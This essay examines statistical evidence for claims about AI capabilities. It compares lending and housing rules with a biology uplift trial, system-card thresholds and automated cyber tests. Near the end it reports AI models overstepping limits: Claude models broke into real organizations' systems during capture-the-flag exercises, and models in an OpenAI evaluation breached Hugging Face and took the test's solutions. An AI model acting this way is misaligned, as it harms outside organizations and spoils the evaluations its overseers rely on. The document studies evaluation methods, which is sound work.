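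HUD also did not define "close proxy," and Rieke and colleagues doubted that experts would agree on a definition. Judges would have had to decide how strongly an input must correlate with race before it counted as one. Regulation B is vague about statistical methods too, but statisticians agree more widely on how to test whether a score predicts default.

The second defense would have weakened the incentive to test a purchased model. HUD reasoned that the user might not know what factors the model considered, and that suing the developer could fix the problem for the whole industry. Rieke and colleagues replied that the Act did not clearly cover every developer, so a plaintiff might be left with nobody to sue. Regulation B's own-data rule, by contrast, does not let a lender rely on the vendor's validation indefinitely. HUD would have accepted as a legal defense something close to the "market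 test" that the OCC had told banks not to trust in 2000.

Other groups objected to the proposal more broadly. The AI Now Institute (2019) called its new requirements unnecessary barriers to claims that could expose discrimination. The ACLU defended the existing rule because it gave companies a reason to drop neutral-looking policies that needlessly shut people out of housing. EPIC (2019), a privacy group, supported publishing the factors and weights in companies' models, which would have let outsiders do some of the checking.

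### From the final rule to 2026

In its final rule that September, HUD (2020) dropped all three defenses, explaining that it was too early to address algorithms more directly. It replaced them with a defense for any policy meant to predict an outcome. The company could try to show that the predicted outcome did not affect a protected group unequally, compared with similar people outside it. For example, a lender might show that the Black borrowers it had approved defaulted at least as often as similar white borrowers, which would suggest that it had not held Black applicants to a higher standard.

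This was an improvement in one respect, because a plaintiff's expert could check default records more easily than a reviewer's opinion. But average default rates can mislead. Suppose a policy in effect accepts white applicants with up to a 10 percent risk of default, but Black applicants only with up to a 5 percent risk.

| Approved borrowers | At 2% risk | At the highest accepted risk | Average default rate |
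|---|---|---|---|
| White | 900 | 100 at 10% | 2.8% |
| Black | 100 | 900 at 5% | 4.7% |

Black borrowers default more often on average even though the lender holds them to a stricter limit. An analyst would have to compare the borrowers who were only just approved to see the stricter limit.

A federal court soon blocked the rule, and HUD restored the 2013 version in March 2023, according to Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). Despite that title, HUD had only proposed to remove the regulations, on January 14, 2026. In an August notice, HUD (2026) still described the removal as a proposal and said it would leave interpretation of the Act to the courts. Judges would then have to decide how much protection a statistically sound model gives a company.

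### What the two agencies left out

| | Regulation B | Regulation Z income models | HUD's 2019 third defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome to validate against | Default, known after a wait | Income, knowable now but often unverified | Varied with the model; no count of unequal effects required |
| Who validates | Creditor, on its own data once it has enough | Not specified | Neutral third party |
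| Legal benefit | Creditor may score age | Issuer may use the estimate to assess ability to pay | Complete defense to a claim about the model's unequal effects |

HUD's neutral reviewer was a useful addition, given the Supreme Court's doubts about the study that Albemarle's own officials ran. But HUD did not specify who would choose or pay the reviewer, or require a test on the company's own applicants or a new review when the applicant pool changed. A landlord could have relied on a report about tenants in another city, unless the plaintiff found out and persuaded the court that the report was inadequate.

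The Board's rule was at least proportionate, since it required little proof and granted little in return. Under HUD's proposal, a lawsuit over unequal effects could have been ended by evidence that did not address those effects. A rule for AI could repeat HUD's mistake if it relaxed the safeguards required of a developer whenever an outside expert called the developer's evaluations "statistically sound". The expert might have confirmed only that the tests give consistent scores, while the decision depends on whether the model can help someone cause serious harm.

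## A trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology

The largest public trial of AI uplift in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported no significant difference in success between novices with and without AI, but the trial was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chance of success.

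### 153 novices and five tasks

None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. All of them took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials, told participants what to achieve but not how, and blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert.

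The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested how much the models could help rather than how well the companies' safeguards worked.

The researchers chose the main outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Success was judged by measurements, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. This was a much better standard than the one at Albemarle's paper mill, where supervisors decided who "did a better job". The researchers also finished their statistical plan before learning who was in which group. One funder, the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

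| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The *P* column gives the probability of a result at least this favorable to AI if AI made no difference. For the main outcome, it is about 76 percent, so that outcome shows no sign of uplift.

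### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

While a lender validating a scorecard tries to show that good and bad accounts differ, a developer making an inability argument tries to show that people with its model do no better than people without it, or not enough better to matter.

A significance test cannot show that. It may find no difference because there is none, or because the trial had too few people to detect one. In the three invented trials below, exactly 5 percent of each group succeeds.

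| People in each group | Successes in each group | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.26 to 3.9 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.55 to 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.76 to 1.3 |

None of these trials finds a significant difference. Yet the smallest is compatible with AI nearly quadrupling the success rate, while the largest rules out an increase of even a half. A common approximation for the interval, on a logarithmic scale, is

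ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes in the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people. When successes are rare, 1/*a* and 1/*b* are large and the interval is wide.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one. Before the trial, they set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest difference they would accept. The cheaper drug passes only if the confidence interval excludes any larger difference. In a trial of AI uplift, the margin is the largest tolerable uplift. If doubling the success rate would be too much, the upper end of the interval for the ratio of success rates has to be below 2.

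With a margin, a small trial no longer helps the developer, because its wide interval will usually cross the margin. The developer therefore has a reason to recruit more people, much as a new lender with five bad accounts has to wait for more data before claiming that its scorecard works.

### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Hong and colleagues did not set a margin, because they designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI rather than to exclude one. Their interval for the main outcome, 0.24 to 2.62, can still be compared with margins a developer or regulator might have chosen. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a range for the difference between the groups, from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better.

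| Uplift to rule out | Upper end of the trial's interval | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate 1.5 times as high | 2.62 times | No |
| Success rate twice as high | 2.62 times | No |
| Success rate three times as high | 2.62 times | Yes |
| 5 percentage points higher | 7 points | No |
| 10 percentage points higher | 7 points | Yes |

A developer has to choose the margin before seeing this table, because otherwise it could pick one that produces whichever result it wants. Statistical methods cannot determine what the margin should be. A lender can calculate its cutoff from the profit on a good loan and the loss on a bad one, but here the loss might be an epidemic, and nobody knows how many people would try to cause one. According to Hong and colleagues, there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful.

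The trial was imprecise mainly because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. The internet group's actual success rate was 6.6 percent, which gave the trial only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

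If AI made no difference and 6.6 percent of both groups succeeded, a trial would need roughly 460 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubled success rate. That is six times as many people as Hong and colleagues had, and each would need a laboratory bench for eight weeks. Ruling out a 50 percent increase in the success rate would take about 1,350 people per group.

Easier tasks would give more precise results. More than half of the participants grew cells, and by the formula above, the interval for that task is about 0.97 to 1.60, which excludes a doubling. But growing cells is routine work in thousands of laboratories, so it matters much less than completing the whole sequence.

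### Signs of a smaller effect

Several of the trial's other results point toward some uplift. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 percent. The upper end of the range happens to match that of the main result, but here it applies to single tasks rather than the three-task sequence.

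Someone judging a new drug would rightly discount these findings. The researchers devised the pooled model after the trial and did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one significant result among regular attenders might be luck. The findings should be discounted less when judging whether a model is safe, because an inability argument has to rule out uplift, and these results make uplift more likely.

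The main analysis also included 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. In a safety trial, this can understate the risk, because people who stop coming get little help from AI and make the two groups look more alike. In a drug trial, including such people is usually the cautious choice because it avoids exaggerating the drug's benefit. A determined attacker would presumably keep working, so the results for regular attenders may be more relevant. Most plausibly, the models of mid-2025 helped these novices somewhat, though probably not enough to get many more of them through the whole sequence in eight weeks.

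### Unable to rule it out

Anthropic had already based a release decision partly on a smaller trial, which concerned planning how to acquire a biological weapon rather than working in a laboratory. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, published that May, covers the trial alongside expert testing, virology questions and other evaluations. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out uplift at the level it had designed its "ASL-3" safeguards for, and released Opus 4 with those safeguards.

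They were meant for models that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons, according to a news article preserved on Longterm Wiki. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in the same article that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models. On whether someone could use it to synthesize a dangerous virus, he said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

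Anthropic put the burden of proof in the right place. It added protections because it could not exclude the uplift, rather than waiting for a significant result. By the same rule, the trial by Hong and colleagues would not have justified removing those protections.

The two trials also covered different parts of the problem. One tested planning, but a good plan does not show that its author could carry it out. The other, by Hong and colleagues, gave participants a stocked laboratory, so it did not test whether they could obtain materials and equipment. A developer would need evidence on both parts to claim that its model gives no meaningful help from beginning to end.

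### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

By 2026 Anthropic had stopped arguing that its strongest models could not help novices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June it had called the same judgment about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models.

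Claude Opus 5.5 followed Mythos 5.1 by three weeks. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), dated September 22, reaches the same conclusion, largely by comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. It also received the same expanded biological safeguards as recent models in the Fable line, Anthropic's version of Mythos for general use.

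The evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, included an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the other. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

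These figures are weaker evidence of uplift than a comparison group would provide, because they depend on people's guesses about how they would have done without the model. Hong and colleagues found reason to distrust such guesses. As their trial went on, participants without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it helped.

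It is also unclear what result would have led to a different decision. The graders estimated that the teams did three weeks' work in about two days. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2, because the threshold concerns replacing experts rather than saving them time. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have counted. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' failings and cause a sudden jump in what they can do. He was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

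His doubt seems justified. Anthropic's conclusion depends on weaknesses in the model, mainly its poor judgment about which ideas are new and which details matter. A better tool, or an expert who supplies the missing judgment, might quickly remove these weaknesses, and modest improvements from one model to the next would give little warning of that change. Still, there is no obvious numerical measure of whether a model can stand in for a leading virologist, and a precise threshold on a poor measure might be worse than an honest judgment.

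The larger problem is that the threshold has changed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected in 2026 that Anthropic had narrowed the CB-2 description from models that significantly help threat actors to models that substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic called this a clarification in its system card, but Mowshowitz considered the new test strictly harder to meet. The change may have mattered within weeks. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which a reader of the earlier description could reasonably have thought enough to meet the threshold.

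This is a judgmental system in Regulation B's terms. Anthropic weighs many kinds of evidence, much as a loan officer does. *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes its policy since February 2026, which is to emphasize yes-or-no thresholds less and overall risk more. That can be a sensible way to decide, but it should not give a developer the freedom that a validated result would.

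To its credit, Anthropic has not claimed all of that freedom. It added protections related to novel weapons to the Mythos 5 generation even though it judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out the gap between that threshold and the actual decision, and proposes intermediate warning levels based on which obstacles a model has begun to remove. With such levels, outsiders would at least know what the company was responding to.

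### Are novices the right people to test?

A trial of uplift is evidence only about the kind of people who took part, just as a credit scorecard can be sound for one lender but not for another.

The participants in the Cambridge trial were a reasonable choice for CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's thresholds, gives people with undergraduate science or engineering degrees as an example of who a CB-1 model could help. Most of the participants were studying for such degrees.

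The participants may still have differed from attackers in how they used AI. Some barely used it, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the best way to get advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but the interval for that comparison was wide too. A tester who wanted the strongest plausible result would have trained people for longer and given them better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

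An attacker might also have more time, more motivation or a partner. It is hard to predict how these advantages would change the uplift from AI, because a persistent person is more likely to succeed with or without it.

Trials for CB-2 need scientists rather than novices, because the question is whether a model can replace an expert whom a capable team lacks. Anthropic has found such scientists among its users. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Skilled specialists are scarce, so trials with them will probably be small and have wide intervals.

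### Is the task the right outcome?

Every trial of uplift has to measure a substitute for the real harm, and the choice of substitute can change the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on questions and coding problems at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is just above the top of the one from the Cambridge laboratory.

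The two results are compatible because knowing what to do and doing it by hand are different skills. In the laboratory, AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not always spot these errors. On one set of long virology questions, even the computer study found no benefit.

For a novice working alone, the laboratory tasks are the better substitute, since that person would have to physically make the weapon. The computer tasks may be more relevant to someone who can hire skilled workers and lacks only a plan. A developer that reported only the laboratory result would repeat Albemarle's mistake, which was to extend a finding about some jobs to others it had not studied.

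The laboratory tasks were easier than a real, continuous project, because participants had the materials at hand and did each task separately. In a longer trial, the AI group's lead at most of the intermediate steps might have turned into more completed sequences, or the group might have stayed stuck where the internet group did.

### How long does the result hold?

A credit scorecard usually takes years to become outdated, but the Cambridge trial was out of date before it ended. During its eight weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Participants got access to both, but to Claude Opus 4.1 only with four days left. The result therefore describes a changing set of models. Another six months passed before Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026.

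The pace of releases has hardly slowed. Mythos 5.1 appeared on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) followed on September 22 and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, making three releases in ten weeks. If researchers had started an eight-week trial of Mythos 5.1 on its release day, Opus 5.5 would have been out for more than a month when they finished.

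If a trial shows that a model gives dangerous help, the finding remains useful because later, stronger models probably do too. But a finding of little uplift, which inability arguments need, becomes less reliable with each stronger model and each improvement in the tools or in people's skill at using them.

Repeating a large human trial for every model is not practical. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted how much the CB-2 judgment depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Developers can instead run quick automated tests on each new model, as banks watch the mix of new applicants while waiting to see who defaults, and repeat the human trial when the scores have moved far enough. (How far is a matter for any rule on retesting, and automated scores have error bars of their own.)

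Anthropic did something similar when it compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. But always comparing a model with the one just before it can hide a large total change. If each of five releases is 10 percent better than the last, every comparison will show a modest change, yet the fifth release will be 61 percent better than the model people tested. A developer that relies on an old trial should measure the change from the models in that trial.

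## Automated cyber tasks as evidence that a model cannot do harm

Testing whether a model can attack computers is much cheaper than running a biology trial. A program sets up a practice target, lets the model attack it, and checks whether the model has found some hidden text. The tester needs no participants or laboratory and can repeat the test on every new model. Arguments that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks therefore depend heavily on automated tasks.

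OpenAI made an inability argument in the summer of 2026. In June it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit (a way of taking advantage of a flaw) in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but that the model "did not autonomously produce" a complete exploit "under the conditions tested". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, describes Sol and a smaller model as "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. OpenAI placed both below its Critical level. The wording changed only slightly, from "did not" to "unable", but an inability argument has to justify that change.

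### From a threat to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, broke that step into smaller ones. At the time, developers relied on inability arguments for most of their models, often without spelling them out. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to the evidence:

1. The developer identifies risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical skills uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest harmful attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
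2. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that can stand in for the attack, such as "capture the flag" exercises, where the flag is text hidden in the target system. It sets a threshold score by finding out how well people of different skill levels do without the model.
3. The developer decides how to run the tasks. The model might work alone or with occasional human help, or people might use it in an uplift trial.
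4. The developer reports the scores, with evidence that it drew out the model's full ability.

If the scores are below the thresholds, the developer concludes that the model does too badly on the proxy tasks to raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", and therefore that this risk model is not a concern. The developer repeats the exercise for other conventional attacks. For new kinds of attack, it has to rely on monitoring after release, because nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't thought of.

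Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons a step might fail. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. A foreign government might have better training data than the evaluators and get better performance from the model. The template is useful mainly because it lets critics challenge a specific step.

The argument's claims are either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that probabilities might be better. This matters because a developer that is 90 percent confident in each of five steps, given the ones before it, should be only 59 percent confident that the whole argument holds.

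### Kimi K3 on the chain

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, and their published results fit this chain well. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed the model, was about to make its weights public and could not withdraw them afterward. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone who wanted to argue that the release was safe would therefore have had to argue that the model was incapable of doing harm. Neither organization argued this, but their results show how strongly the evidence could support that argument.

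| Step | Writing exploits | Attacking a company network |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model (inferred) | Attacker has the model turn a known flaw into full control of a program | Attacker with a foothold in a network has the model take it over |
| Proxy task | ExploitBench: 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | "The Last Ones": a simulated network of about 20 machines and an attack of 32 steps |
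| Kimi K3 | Full control in 0 of 41 | All 32 steps in 1 of 10 attempts; 17 steps on average |
| Leading models | Full control in 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 steps on average; the best two finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at the network attack is enough to disprove the claim that it cannot carry one out. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. If they had run only five of the ten attempts, they would have had an even chance of seeing no success.

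The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built path to the goal. Kimi K3's one success is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against well-defended networks.

The claim about exploits still stands for now. The leading models' scores support it because they show that a capable model can pass the tasks. If every model failed, a zero might mean only that the test is broken. For a similar reason, Regulation B requires lenders to compare good customers with bad ones.

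### What zero out of 41 rules out

If a model has probability *p* of solving a randomly chosen task, it fails *n* independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tasks, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 41 | 7.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
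| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Kimi K3's score of zero is thus compatible with a success rate as high as 7 percent. To get that bound below 1 percent, a tester needs to run 299 independent tasks and see the model fail all of them. Few organizations can afford 299 good exploit exercises, since experts have to write and check them.

The usual error bar hides this uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report a standard error with every score. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is

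√[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*]

where *s* is the share it passed, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. If *s* is zero, so is the standard error, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the model failed 41 tasks or only one.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected to using this formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, on small tests. They simulated thousands of evaluations with known true success rates. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller tests. They recommended Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions.

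| Kimi K3's result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 41 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.6% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% |

(The Wilson figure for 0 of 41 is higher than the 7 percent above mainly because it comes from a two-sided interval.)

Miller's paper and the one by Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Both recommend error bars on every score, and Miller's method suits benchmarks with thousands of questions. But tests of dangerous capabilities tend to be small, and an argument that a model lacks a capability requires scores near zero, where the usual formula for error bars is least reliable.

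Miller also calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between two models. By the same formula, a test with 41 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2, until then the strongest openly available model, scored 24 percent. That eight-point gap could easily be noise, although Kimi K3 also got further in the simulated network. Developers who apply an old trial's result to a new model because the two models have similar scores need tests with many more than 41 tasks.

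A developer can also act when its tests fail to rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

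### Tasks that come in families

These bounds assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose a test has 50 tasks in ten families of five, and each family involves the same program. A model that does not understand the program will probably fail all five, so the fifth failure adds little to the first four. Statisticians estimate how many independent tasks the set is worth with the formula

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

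where *m* is the number of tasks in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 tasks are worth about 17, and the upper bound after 50 failures rises from 5.8 to about 16 percent.

The correlation varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at about 0.74 for school mathematics problems that differ only in details such as the numbers, and at 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. Scores on 100 mathematics problems from ten templates varied more than three times as much from one draw to another as scores on 100 problems from 100 templates. The usual 95 percent interval contained the true value only about half the time.

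ExploitBench is an extreme case, because all 41 tasks concern one engine.

| Correlation | 50 tasks in ten families: worth | Upper bound after all fail | 41 tasks in one family: worth | Upper bound after all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.8% | 41 | 7.0% |
| 0.037 | 44 | 6.6% | 17 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 16% | 2 | 78% |
| 0.74 | 13 | 21% | 1.3 | 89% |

The higher figures for ExploitBench are rough because the formula was not meant for such small effective samples. They also apply only to a claim about software in general. For a claim about V8 alone, the bound is still 7 percent if the 41 flaws are a fair sample of V8's flaws.

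We cannot tell from the 41 results which correlation is right, because estimating it takes at least two families. Miller's correction for related questions, which tripled one benchmark's standard error, does not help either, because it still gives a standard error of zero when the model fails every task. A test drawn from one source can mislead badly. When Qiu repeatedly drew 40 programming tasks from a single project, a standard method that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole projects produced intervals that never contained the model's true score.

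Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other models' results on a broader set of tasks. For the programming benchmark, results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan a test of a typical new one. UK AISI and CAISI could try this with the results they have for other models on more kinds of task. They did give Kimi K3's overall cyber score a wider interval than other models' scores because it came from one benchmark.

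### Fifty attempts

An attacker can try again, so a 5 percent chance of success per attempt becomes 92 percent over 50 independent attempts. Retrying helps most with writing exploits, because attackers can work on their own copy of the software without alerting anyone, and they can easily tell when an exploit works. In a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack.

Attempts may not be independent, though. Here are two invented models with the same average score on 100 tasks.

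| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5% chance on every task | Always solves 5 tasks, never the other 95 |
| Tasks solved with one attempt each | About 5 | 5 |
| Tasks solved with 50 attempts each | About 92 | 5 |

Model A is far more dangerous in the hands of someone willing to keep trying, but a test with one attempt per task cannot distinguish it from model B. More tasks tighten the bound on the average success rate, while more attempts at each task show what repeated tries can achieve. An argument that a model cannot do harm needs some of both, so a tester with a limited budget has to divide it between them.

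Giving a model longer attempts can matter as much as giving it more attempts. Testers limit how many tokens, or pieces of words, a model may read and write. Until late 2025, raising the limit seldom changed a result because models got stuck early. Since then, UK AISI and the security company Irregular have found that recent models can make productive use of limits 10 to 50 times larger. Kimi K3 had 100 million tokens per attempt in the simulated network, and these results don't show whether it would have finished more often with a billion.

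A score of zero can also become outdated without a new product launch. No model had completed UK AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", until a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI noted that its estimates can change considerably with later versions of the same model. Developers who rely on a failed test should record which version failed and how large its budget was.

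### Do the tasks measure the ability to attack?

Better statistics cannot make up for tasks that measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review of construct validity in 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. For each benchmark, 29 reviewers assessed what it was meant to measure, its tasks and its scoring. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many of the others may have ranked models on differences that were due to chance.

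The tasks should also cover every important aspect of the ability (content validity). ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw, so it does not test whether the model can find one. The Last Ones covers more of an attack but leaves out the defenders. Neither tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, an ability that meets one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical. For Astra, OpenAI added expert-led assessments, in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

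*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that use the scores themselves. Different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Kimi K3's scores meet the first check fairly well. The model ranks above GLM-5.2 and below the leading models on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern, in which the model had no verified solutions on the hardest set of tasks but made meaningful progress toward some.

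The second check is harder because a stronger model tends to do better at nearly everything. If cyber scores mostly follow general ability, it is suspicious when a model excels at programming but fails every hacking exercise. The model may lack the skill, but the testers may have used poor prompts or the model may have refused to try. Anyone who argues that the model is incapable should explain the gap as well as report the low score.

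The answer key may also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and automatically graded only their final answers. If the key to such a test contains a mistake, a correct answer counts as a failure.

Errors of this kind make a model look less capable, and they are most likely on the hardest tasks, where the model may know more than the person who wrote the answer key. If a grader misses a quarter of real successes, the upper bound on the success rate after 50 recorded failures must be divided by 0.75, which raises it from 5.8 percent to 7.8 percent. Capture-the-flag exercises are less prone to these errors because the flag is an exact string. But an exercise may have a fault that makes the flag impossible to reach, and then any model would score zero, regardless of its ability.

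Testers have more reason to investigate a surprising success than a convenient failure. When Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws in training, so it built a set of 20 more recent flaws. A developer should be just as suspicious of an unexpected zero. It could ask an expert to read the records of a sample of failed attempts and check that a known solution still works.

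### Simulations connected to the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic learned that some of its cyber tests had not run under the conditions it had assumed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

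The mistake was hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some from runs that also had internet access. It found the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. A model's description of its surroundings is poor evidence of what they are, though whether a model can recognize a test is a separate problem.

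An open internet connection can make a score too high or too low. A model might look up an answer online and seem more capable than it is. But Anthropic's account implies that at least one exercise had no solution within its intended scope. A model that stayed within that scope would have failed however capable it was, and the tester could have counted the failure as evidence of inability.

In July OpenAI disclosed that models in an evaluation of advanced hacking had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and taken the test's solutions from its database. The test environment was supposed to be highly isolated. A score based on those solutions would be worthless as a measure of how well the models could do the intended tasks. The break-in was much better evidence of what they could do to a real company.

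The disclosure came on July 21, twelve days after the system card that called GPT-5.6 "unable" to attack hardened targets from end to end. Whether the two conflict depends on which models took part in the break-in (Astra did not) and on how well protected a system must be to count as hardened. At the least, the break-in shows why anyone claiming inability should define "hardened" before the tests begin.

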